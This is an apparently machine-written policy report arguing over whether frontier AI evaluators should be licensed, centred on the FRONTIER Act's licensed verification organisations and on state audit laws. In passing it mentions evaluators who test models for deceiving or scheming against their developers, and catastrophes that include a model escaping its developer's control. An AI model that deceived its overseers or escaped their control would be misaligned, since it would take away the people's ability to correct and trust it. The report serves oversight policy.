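# The case that licensing frontier AI evaluators is premature or harmful

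## What licensing an evaluator means and how evaluators are chosen now

Frontier AI evaluators are organisations outside an AI company that test its most capable models or assess how the company manages the risks those models pose. The name comes from "frontier model", which American state laws define as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale few companies can afford. Evaluation is still largely voluntary, but that began to change in 2026. Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of the biggest developers, the Massachusetts Senate voted for outside testing every four months, and members of Congress drafted bills that would reserve some of the work for evaluators with a government licence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) records calls for outside assessment from policymakers, campaigners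 and the industry itself.

The debate over licensing evaluators is narrower than the debate over outside evaluation. Someone can want outsiders to evaluate every large AI developer and still doubt that a government can yet tell which outsiders are qualified to do it.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do despite its safeguards. For example, an evaluator with biological training might test whether a model could help somebody produce a pathogen. The evaluator could give a long series of laboratory problems to a version without safeguards, to learn how much the model knows, and then try to get the same help from the version on sale. The findings apply to one model at one moment and may not hold for the next version.

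An audit is a structured check of a developer's claims, practices or compliance against a stated criterion. In the American state laws, the criterion is mostly the developer's own frontier AI framework, which sets out how the company will assess and reduce catastrophic risk. If the framework promises a biological test before every release, an auditor can establish from records and interviews that the test took place and that a senior person saw the result before launch. The auditor may still not know whether the test was any good. An audit may use evaluations as evidence, but a company can pass while selling a dangerous model if its framework is weak, or fail over sloppy records even though its model is harmless.

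Josephine Schwab, a researcher with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, divides the work further in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*. Besides the compliance audit, Schwab wants assessors to repeat the developer's capability tests in case the company picked flattering ones, to attack the safeguards as a hostile user would, and to judge whether the framework is adequate to the risks. Schwab thinks this last task is arguably the most important, and also the hardest to put into practice because no authoritative standard for adequacy exists. Skill at tracing who signed off a release is poor evidence of skill at breaking a safeguard, so a single licence for "AI evaluators" would have to cover several kinds of work or specify one.

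### Registration, accreditation, licence and provisional recognition

Governments have several ways to designate a firm as fit for a job, and it is easy to use the word "licensing" too loosely for all of them. They differ in whom they exclude and in what the public can learn from them.

Registration means being added to an official list, usually on the applicant's own statement and without a test of competence. Somebody who opens a sandwich shop in England registers with the local council, which charges nothing and cannot refuse, so this sort of registration shuts out almost nobody. A customer who looks up the shop can confirm that it exists and see who runs it, but can't learn anything about the state of the kitchen until an inspector has visited.

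In accreditation, an authorised body with expertise in the field examines an organisation and formally confirms that it is competent and impartial for a defined kind of work. A laboratory that tests drinking water might be accredited to measure lead but not to count bacteria. A laboratory without accreditation can still sell tests, though it will lose the customers who require a certificate.

A licence is government permission to do something. Doing it without a licence may be illegal, as with driving, or the unlicensed work may not satisfy a legal requirement. The second case is more relevant to AI. An unlicensed evaluator could still test models and publish its findings, but a developer could not use its report to meet a legal duty, so the paid work would go to licence holders. Accreditation has the same effect when a law accepts reports only from accredited bodies. A licence also shows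 the public that the government considers the holder fit, but this assurance is only as reliable as the examination behind it.

Provisional recognition lets an evaluator work for a limited time or within a limited scope before meeting the full requirements. Similarly, a learner driver may use the road with an experienced driver in the next seat, and in Britain the car carries a red L to alert others. Provisional recognition shuts out fewer evaluators at the start, but it depends on people knowing that the status is provisional, and a press release announcing a clean report could easily omit that.

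### How developers choose their evaluators

As of December 2026, no state or federal agency in the United States licenses frontier evaluators, and no American law yet in force requires a developer to hire one. The developer picks the evaluator, and the two sign a contract. The developer also decides which version of the model the evaluator tests, how many days it has, which documents it sees, and whether the safeguards are on. The contract's confidentiality terms determine how much the public will learn about the evaluation.

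The pool of evaluators is small. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how long and difficult a task an AI agent can complete on its own. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive or scheme against their developers. SecureBio works on biological risk, and Irregular works on hacking. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce, do similar testing. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, CAISI has agreements to evaluate models before release with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Those agreements are also voluntary. The White House briefly considered a compulsory review in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, but the June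 executive order set up a voluntary scheme.

Anthropic has voluntarily given METR access resembling an employee's. An outsider with an ordinary account sees only the product. Someone with access like an employee's can also examine internal tools and records and question staff, and these sources contain much of what matters about a company's safety practices. But METR had no legal right to this access. Anthropic chose the evaluator and set the terms, and a rival is free to offer only a few days with a finished model.

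Schwab objects that this way of hiring gives developers leverage over the findings, because they pay the assessor and decide whether to hire it again. Even an evaluator that takes no fee needs access to the model, and needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next one. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this has softened a report, since usually only the evaluator and the developer have seen the evidence.

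### What the laws require of the evaluator

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Legislators in California and New York wrote outside evaluation into their bills but later removed it.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to CSIS, its drafters added a requirement in July 2025 that developers retain an outside auditor, but deleted it before the final vote. The law therefore only requires developers to disclose whether and how they use third parties, and it sets no qualifications for those third parties. California has since returned to the idea of mandatory audits. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) lists it among the places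 that want them and says lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the legislature first passed it with an audit requirement, which was removed during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. The act still requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it does not define a qualified assessor. Schwab objects that a developer complies equally well whether it hires rigorous evaluators or "cursory tick-box consultants". Schwab proposes that the state office that administers the act draw up accreditation criteria, and that developers choose their own assessors in the meantime, for perhaps 18 months.

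Illinois kept its audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026), reporting for Capitol News Illinois, called the annual third-party audit a first in the nation. The requirement applies to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first crosses that threshold, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency reports, and assesses its internal controls. This is an audit in the strict sense, and the act does not require the auditor to test a model.

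The Illinois text covers auditors' qualifications briefly. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make the fee depend on the result. Nobody has to approve the auditor beforehand, so the developer judges the auditor's competence first, and presumably the state attorney general, who alone can sue over violations, judges it second. "Generally accepted auditing standards" has a settled meaning in accounting, but the first auditors will largely have to work out what it means for a frontier AI framework. The audit provision also doesn't stop a developer from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked the following year.

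The act's disclosure rules partly substitute for a credential. The auditor's report must describe the methods used and the information reviewed, list the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. An expert reader could recognize a weak audit from these documents if the redactions leave enough detail. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may also restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises.

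Developers may struggle to find an auditor. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects the requirements to constrain the pool of auditors significantly in the short term. Its *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that traditional auditors may not know AI safety, while AI safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits or may lack the independence that the act demands. The firm advises developers to start looking now and to consider whether cybersecurity auditors could learn the subject by 2028. This is sensible advice for a client, but it also shows how much the "demonstrated competence" requirement leaves to the judgment of the developer hiring the auditor.

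The Massachusetts proposal goes much further, but it is not law. It began as an amendment to an economic development bill, and its text survives as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). A large developer would have to commission an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. At least once every 120 days, it would also have to engage an outside evaluator to assess each type of catastrophic risk its models pose. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and could ask questions that the developer must reasonably answer. It would examine whether the models can automate AI research and state whether it disagrees with the developer's published risk report. The evaluator, not the developer, would publish the public version of the assessment.

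For the audit, the Massachusetts text repeats the Illinois wording on competence, but its rules on independence are tighter. An auditor or evaluator may have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Before each engagement, it must certify its independence in writing to the attorney general and disclose its sources of funding and its other recent work for the company. This amounts to a small registration scheme that covers only independence. To address competence, the attorney general would later publish qualification standards for evaluators, explore a licensing system, and find money for new organisations that want to enter the field. The attorney general could also rate evaluators on their rigour and track record, partly using feedback from the developers they had examined.

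Developers that already qualify would have to commission evaluations from 1 January 2027, but the attorney general would have a year from the act's effective date to produce the plan containing the standards. About three rounds of evaluations could take place before anyone had settled who was qualified to carry them out. The amendment's text supports reading this either as carelessness or as a decision to let the work begin and write the standards from experience.

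We should know within weeks whether any of it becomes law. State senator Will Brownsberger's page on the measure, *Economic Development Bill*, lists the amendment as part of the bill the Senate passed. According to Mendelsohn (2026), *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, the House had already passed its own version by 148 to 2, with no frontier AI provisions, and on 30 July both chambers appointed negotiators to reconcile the two. The bill was still in negotiation on 3 December. It lapses unless it reaches the governor by the time the session ends on 5 January 2027. In Lisinski (2026), *Lower your expectations*, the House majority leader, Michael Moran, said he did not believe the legislature would finish every bill then in negotiation.

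The AI industry is split over the Massachusetts proposal, which Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, described as an attempt at the most stringent state safeguards in the country. Anthropic and the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project support it, while OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. In a letter, OpenAI's executives asked lawmakers to consider an annual audit modeled on Illinois's instead and warned against "fragmented oversight" across the states. OpenAI was therefore prepared to accept some outside audit, but objected to the proposed frequency and to having different rules in each state.

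A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would require outside audits, though CSIS judged it far from approval. Virginia came closest to licensing. Early versions of its SB 384 would have created a licence for verifiers, but the act that passed only directs a legislative commission to study the idea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In Europe, companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI accept outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find adequate experts. By including the second exception, the drafters acknowledged that there might not be enough experts. CSIS reports heated argument over the rule even in this reduced form.

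The nearest US deadline, 31 December 2026, comes from the White House. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December, the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end-of-year deadline. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), named them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

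Neither of those dates comes with a required qualification for the auditor. The companies are to choose their auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due and a year before Illinois requires any audits. Six very large companies are therefore looking for auditors at the same time, in a pool that Latham & Watkins already thought too small for 2028. A company that misses the date will break a promise to the president but won't violate any statute.

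Requirements to hire an evaluator are arriving faster than any agreed way to tell good evaluators from bad ones. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act (a discussion draft from June 2026) would both address this with a federal licence. A draft bill from Anthropic would have evaluators register without needing a licence.

Critics of licensing argue that an examination written today would lock in current methods while the science is still changing from month to month. They expect a licence to protect the few organisations able to qualify first and to keep out newcomers with better tests. They also fear capture, in which the licensing office comes to favour the evaluators and developers it oversees, and false assurance, in which government approval gives the public more confidence in a model than the evidence justifies. Defenders of a credential answer that without one,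 any firm can call itself an AI auditor, and a developer can choose the most accommodating firm and buy a worthless clean report.

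## The FRONTIER Act's licence for evaluators

The most detailed plan to license frontier evaluators in the United States is H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Congress has not passed it, but the bill is still worth studying because it specifies what the states left vague, namely how an official would decide that an evaluator is good enough and what would happen if the evaluator turned out not to be.

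### Two duties, only one of which needs a licence

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties grow with its size. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. If the company also took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, it is a "large frontier developer" and must publish and follow a frontier AI framework. If its revenue exceeds $5 billion and its spending is at least $10 billion, it is a "very large frontier developer". The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) puts the number of very large developers at roughly five.

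Section 4(c) requires every large developer, including the very large ones, to hire an outside auditor once a year to check its compliance. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" but does not need a licence. The rules on competence, fees and financial ties follow the Illinois law almost word for word.

Section 5 also requires very large developers, and only them, to retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to continually assess whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, even for models that only their own staff use. For example, the compliance auditor checks whether someone ran the biological test promised in the framework, while the IVO must judge whether such a test could reveal a dangerous model.

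| | Compliance audit, section 4(c) | Ongoing assessment, section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must commission it | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Who may do it | Any competent third party | A licensed IVO |
| What it settles | Whether the company followed its own framework | Whether the framework and the company's precautions are adequate |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
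| Who gets the report first | The developer | The developer and the government, at the same moment |

The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted records on request, along with access to its systems, and let it question staff. After each report, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it will do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether that is enough. An IVO that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the model within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the company to stop using it.

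Outside such an emergency, the bill gives the IVO little power to enforce its recommendations. Section 5 does not clearly compel a developer to carry them out. Section 3 mentions rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it is unclear whether the developer or the IVO would have to act. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to push companies to close gaps early.

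### What changed after the June draft

Seven weeks earlier, Obernolte and Trahan had published a discussion draft that applied the licence more widely, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have needed the same licensed IVO to do both its compliance audit and its adequacy assessment, twice a year. The sponsors have since confined the licence to the hardest judgments about the biggest companies. A company with $2 billion in revenue, which would have needed an IVO under the June draft, needs only a competent auditor under the July bill.

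They also changed the licensor, which in the June draft was the director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft lists $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, the power to charge fees to IVOs and large developers, and permission to pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The July bill gives the licensing role to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and does not mention CAISI.

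*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the Under Secretary's position in a single line of its definitions. The bill provides no budget, no special hiring power and only a narrow right to collect fees. Yet the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, set minimum standards for developers' frameworks and define a substantial change to a model. The post expresses doubt that CAISI would have done well either, after the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, but predicts that a new office starting from nothing would do worse.

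Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that CAISI could supply respected methods while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. An agency that invents a test may be a poor judge of a rival test, which is a reason to separate the two roles. But King also wants Congress to fund CAISI heavily, which the July bill doesn't do. As the bill is drafted, the official who decides whether an evaluator is competent would have no testers of their own and no assured help from those elsewhere in the same department.

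The sponsors also dropped an expiry date from the July version and put nothing equivalent in its place. The June provisions on frameworks and IVOs would have lapsed after three years. That was valuable for such a young field because it would have forced Congress to reconsider the licence after it had been tried.

### How an evaluator would gain and lose a licence

Section 3(c) contains instructions for writing the licensing rules. Applicants, rather than the government, supply the evaluation methods. Each applicant sends the Under Secretary a plan that sets out the tests and measures the applicant proposes to use, how it would recommend corrections and check that the developer made them, and how it would keep its methods up to date as models change. The plan also names any subcontractors and describes the staff's technical qualifications.

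Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated independence from the AI industry, and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Panels of experts on particular risks may advise the Under Secretary, who makes the decision.

The bill also requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence upon a finding that its plan was misleading, that it seriously departed from the plan, that a change compromised its independence, or that it breached its duties. An honest and careful IVO could also lose its licence under this requirement, because the grounds include technology making its methods obsolete and models it had verified failing to reach the acceptable level of mitigation.

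An IVO has one defence against that last ground. It must show that it had identified the weakness in a report and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure came from the developer's refusal to make it. For example, an outsider might find an easy way around the biological safeguards of a model that an IVO had cleared. The IVO would lose its licence if its tests had never tried that route, even if no other evaluator would have tried it. This gives IVOs good reason to test thoroughly, but also a reason to list every imaginable weakness, each with a recommendation, which would make their reports longer and less useful.

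### The timetable

The duty to retain an IVO starts one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client, or 90 days after a company becomes very large, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for the first licence.

Suppose the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027. The licensing rules would be due at the end of June 2027, and the first compliance audits would start by 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's own audit duty begins. If the Under Secretary licensed an IVO on the day the rules came out, the largest developers would have until the end of June 2028 to retain one. An IVO must report at least every six months, so the first assessment might not arrive until the end of 2028, two years after enactment. If the office took a year to approve its first applicant, the wait would be three years. If it never approved anybody, the duty to retain an IVO would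 never begin.

The limits on state law have no such delay. Section 9 bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. King reads the clause as covering new state laws, and the word "new" leaves it arguable whether existing laws are covered. On the sponsors' reading, the Illinois audit requirement would end the day the bill is signed, two or three years before the licensed assessments begin.

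Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), made this complaint in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. He expects the market for private assessors to take years to set up and objects that the limits on the states would be permanent. The Act's text supports him on both points, although the unlicensed compliance audit would fill part of the gap after the first year. A simple amendment could keep the state laws in force until the first IVO reports arrived.

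### Whether methods written by the applicant prevent a freeze

The FRONTIER Act names no specific tests and contains no licensing examination that could lock in today's methods. Two IVOs could hold licences for different methods, and each would need a procedure for keeping its methods current. Fathom's main argument for the bill is that this flexibility lets competing licensed verifiers improve their methods, while the government revokes the licence of any whose work does not hold up. King likewise thinks that writing today's standards into statute would leave the law misguided or irrelevant as the models change.

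They are right about the statute, but a licensing office can also make methods rigid, and the bill offers less protection against that. Once the Under Secretary has approved a plan, a serious departure from it is grounds for revoking the licence. An IVO that discovers a better test can probably use it if its plan includes a procedure for replacing tests. If the new test falls outside the plan, the bill provides no way to amend the plan, and whether the IVO could use the test would depend on regulations nobody has written. Applicants would also quickly learn which plans the office approves. Copying the last successful application would be safest, so the first approved plan could become a template for the rest.

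The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments. The bill requires a yearly review of the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, but not of those for assessments, which depend on methods that can go out of date within months.

Revoking licences for obsolete methods might counteract all this, but it is a drastic remedy. With three or four IVOs serving five developers, withdrawing one licence could leave a developer unable to meet a duty that carries a fine of up to $1 million a day. An official would therefore be more likely to raise the problem privately than to revoke the licence, and a duty to revoke that officials are afraid to use would not push evaluators to update their methods.

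The bill itself defines which developers the rules cover. King, who otherwise admires the bill's flexibility, objects that the Under Secretary may raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so a developer that learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power could fall outside the law. King also notes that a research company with little revenue could spend far more than $10 billion and never need an IVO.

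### Whether anyone could make the adequacy finding today

An IVO's plan must be adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable when it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve the model in one of several ways, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack on its own or escaping its developer's control.

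The definition looks sensible until one puts numbers in it. Take a model that should bring $50 billion in benefits and could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. On a simple calculation of expected value, the two balance when the chance of disaster is 5 per cent:

0.05 × $1 trillion = $50 billion

A 4 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster would be acceptable and a 6 per cent chance would not. Many readers will think 4 per cent far too high, but an official could answer that objection to the standard by reading "outweigh" more cautiously. The licensor would also need an IVO's methods to tell 4 per cent from 6 per cent, which no present test of a model can do. An evaluator that finds a model answers more virology questions than an expert cannot convert this result into the probability that someone will use the model to start an epidemic. The evaluator would also have to estimate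 the benefits, about which a biosecurity group has no special knowledge.

Read literally, then, the Act requires a finding that no applicant can currently support. The word "ensure" makes this even harder, because an IVO can recommend a safeguard but cannot install it. An Under Secretary who applied the text literally would have to refuse every applicant. The duty to retain an IVO begins only with the first licence, so none of section 5 would take effect.

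A more practical official would treat "adequate" as "as good as the field can currently offer". The instruction to take account of "best practices" when writing the minimum requirements gives this reading some support, and it would get the system running. But the public would see a federal finding that an evaluator's methods are adequate to ensure protection from catastrophe, when the official meant only that they were the best available. The sponsors could avoid both outcomes by changing the test. For instance, they could require applicants to submit a plan that meets or improves on the best current methods, and to state what it cannot detect. They already require IVOs to describe limitations in their assessment reports, so requiring a similar statement on the licence would be a small change.

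The bill also doesn't offer licences limited to particular risks. An IVO must be responsible for evaluating every kind of catastrophic risk, though it may subcontract parts of the work to specialists. A group that is excellent on biological weapons but has no expertise in hacking could work under another organisation's licence or find partners.

### Which experts count as independent

For the compliance audit, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But an IVO must show independence from "the artificial intelligence industry" as a whole. The rules would cover its funding, leaders and staff.

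Much depends on how strictly the Under Secretary applies this test, because the people who know most about frontier models have usually worked with the companies that make them. An evaluator may have taken a developer's money for earlier tests or relied on free access to its models. Its best researcher may have left a developer two years ago and still own shares. King hopes that "engineers formerly at major AI companies" will set up IVOs, but a strict test would exclude those engineers. An evaluator could not avoid the problem by subcontracting, because subcontractors must meet the same rules on conflicts of interest.

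An IVO's fees would come from the AI industry, so the rules can't treat every payment from a developer as a breach. The bill's instructions for the rules require only "adequate" independence, which leaves the Under Secretary room to require former employees to sell their shares and stay away from their old employer's models for a few years. On balance, the test need not exclude the expert groups. But an applicant can't tell from the bill whether it would qualify, and a small nonprofit may hesitate to spend a year on an application that could fail because of a rule that hasn't been written yet.

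### Immunity from lawsuits

An accountant who carelessly approves false accounts may have to compensate investors who relied on them, and the threat of a lawsuit makes the accountant check. Section 5(q) removes most of that threat for a licensed IVO. If a catastrophic risk from a model it assessed comes to pass, nobody can sue the IVO for the resulting loss under federal or state law, as long as it held a licence when it made the assessment.

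The one exception is "willful misconduct" that causes death or serious physical injury. The bill borrows the definition from a federal statute that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A victim would have to show that the IVO acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded a known or obvious danger so great that harm was very likely to outweigh any benefit. The proof must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. The victim cannot demand documents from the IVO until a court has ruled on the IVO's motion to dismiss. An IVO that followed the section and all applicable regulations and guidance cannot have committed willful misconduct.

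An IVO therefore cannot be held liable for carelessness, even gross carelessness. No exception covers property damage either. If a model that an IVO had knowingly cleared on false grounds helped somebody destroy $3 billion worth of power stations without injuring anyone, the owners could not recover anything from the IVO.

The case for immunity is that few organisations would do the work without it. A nonprofit with a budget of $20 million could not survive one claim for a disaster on this scale, and an insurer would struggle to price the cover when nobody can estimate the probability. If only firms rich enough to bear the risk took part, the pool would probably be smaller and less expert. Some protection therefore seems necessary, but the drafters could have capped an IVO's liability at a multiple of its fees or limited it to cases of gross negligence. Either would have left IVOs a reason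 to be careful without making the work uninsurable.

An IVO's main remaining risk is losing its licence. Section 5(o) forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, but the fines in the next subsection apply only to developers. An IVO that lied would lose its licence and might be prosecuted under the general law against false statements to the government. One that was merely lazy would face no consequences until someone noticed. The immunity covers only licence holders, so the unlicensed compliance auditor in section 4(c) is still exposed to ordinary lawsuits, even though it makes the easier judgment.

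### The theory of regulatory markets and the argument from capture

The bill puts into law an idea that King traces to April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. Hadfield and Clark believe that governments lack the specialised knowledge to write good technical rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. Under their proposal, the government would choose an outcome, such as a limit on a certain risk. It would then license private regulators able to achieve that outcome and require each company to buy the services of one. The private regulators would compete to find the best way to achieve it. Officials would no longer need to understand every model, but they would have to judge whether the private regulators were achieving the outcome.

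Capture by developers is the most obvious threat to this arrangement, because the leverage that Schwab objects to in today's contracts would remain under the licence. A very large developer picks its IVO, and section 5 contains no rule against replacing one after a critical report. Section 5 also omits section 4(c)'s ban on fees that depend on the result, so the Under Secretary would have to add one by regulation. In a market of about five customers, an IVO with two clients could lose half its income by offending one of them. It could avoid this without falsifying anything, by choosing gentler tests when it writes its plan or accepting a developer's explanation sooner.

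King expects competition to have the opposite effect, because no developer wants an IVO with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But an IVO that is quick, cheap and easily satisfied would suit developers, as customers, even better. Competition therefore improves assessments only if something outside the market punishes leniency.

Developers could also capture the licensing office, which is supposed to impose the penalties. An Under Secretary with no testers would learn about frontier models mainly from IVOs and the companies. The expert panels would probably draw on the same small community. The office would also be embarrassed to admit that an IVO it had licensed was a poor choice.

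The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* raises a related suspicion, arguing that large companies ask for rules that they already satisfy but that smaller ones must build a department to meet. This argument is weaker against the licence itself, because a company that has spent under $10 billion on AI never has to hire an IVO. The largest developers would benefit less from burdening small rivals than from influencing which evaluators get approved and how demanding those evaluators are.

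Hadfield and Clark reply that the private regulator chooses the means, but the government sets the goal and controls the licence. A regulator that is too lenient with its clients can lose that licence. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, similarly wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Fathom has a stake in the success of an idea it championed, though it is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations.

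This reply works well where failures are frequent and visible. If a private inspector passes dirty kitchens, customers fall ill within days and the city can cancel the inspector's contract. If AI catastrophes are rare, several years without one would tell us little about which IVOs were any good. Section 5(h) of the bill offers a better answer than the one its supporters usually give. It lets the Under Secretary order a fresh assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. A second IVO could repeat a sample of the first one's work, which would reveal leniency before anyone was harmed. The Under Secretary doesn't have to use this power, though, and an office without a budget may not use it much. If Congress wanted to spend money on making the regulatory market work, it would do best to fund regular repeat assessments.

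The opposite danger is political control. Other under secretaries of commerce need a presidential nomination and a Senate vote, as the LessWrong post observes, but the Secretary of Commerce would appoint this one without either. The Canary Institute calls the Under Secretary "an at-will appointee with no budget", and adds that a fixed term might not have helped, because a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 ended removal protections for agency officials. The tests for a licence are also broad enough to justify almost any decision. Nobody can prove that a plan is adequate to ensure safety, so the Under Secretary could always find some element inadequate. An administration that disliked an evaluator's views, or wanted to spare a friendly company an awkward report, could give a plausible technical reason for revoking the evaluator's licence. With only a few IVOs in business, revoking one licence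 would be enough to warn the others.

The FRONTIER Act includes safeguards against abuse of power over developers. If the Secretary of Commerce suspends a model in an emergency, section 8 gives the developer a rapid hearing, puts the burden of proof on the government and sends disputes to a named court. Section 3 gives an IVO that loses its licence nothing comparable. The general law on federal agencies would normally entitle it to a warning, a chance to put things right and a review in court, but a small organisation whose clients must find another licensed IVO at once may not survive long enough to use those protections.

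Hadfield and Clark's theory is less useful here, because it depends on a government that wants the licensing to succeed. The bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments and revoke licences without any emergency, which is more power than King implies in saying that Commerce would set the criteria and "intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's best safeguard is that other people see the results. State attorneys general, who come from both parties, may opt in to receive the assessment reports, and the developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days. That would make a damning report hard to suppress, but an Under Secretary could still deny a licence to the evaluator most likely to write one.

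The power to revoke licences can be used against IVOs captured by developers, but it can also be used to control IVOs politically, so strengthening it reduces the first risk and increases the second. Requiring Senate confirmation for the licensor and giving IVOs a quick, independent appeal would reduce the political risk without helping lenient IVOs.

Section 7 adds an outside check by requiring the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, whether they can meet demand, what keeps newcomers out and how independent IVOs are of the AI industry. GAO does not answer to the Commerce Department, and published figures on refused applicants or IVOs with one dominant client would help to expose both sorts of capture. It is still a modest safeguard. The first report would be due one year after enactment,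 at least six months before any developer had to retain an IVO, so it would describe a nearly empty market. The section does not require GAO to check the quality of the assessments. GAO can recommend changes but cannot make them, and because the bill has no expiry date, Congress would not have to act on the report.

### Supporters, critics and the bill's prospects

OpenAI is the bill's most prominent corporate supporter, with reservations. On 9 September 2026 its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Six days later Lehane told lawmakers in Washington that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for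 third-party assessment. OpenAI may sincerely prefer one national rule, but assessments every six months would also be less frequent than the 120-day evaluations it opposed in Massachusetts.

The July revision won over some people who had disliked the June draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called that draft "net-negative as written", but King quotes him calling the revision "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode, a safety group, thought it "meaningfully better". Capitol Releases carries an endorsement from a member of the Carnegie Endowment's technology team, who praises federal third-party evaluation as a fast way to build capacity and learn what companies do with models internally.

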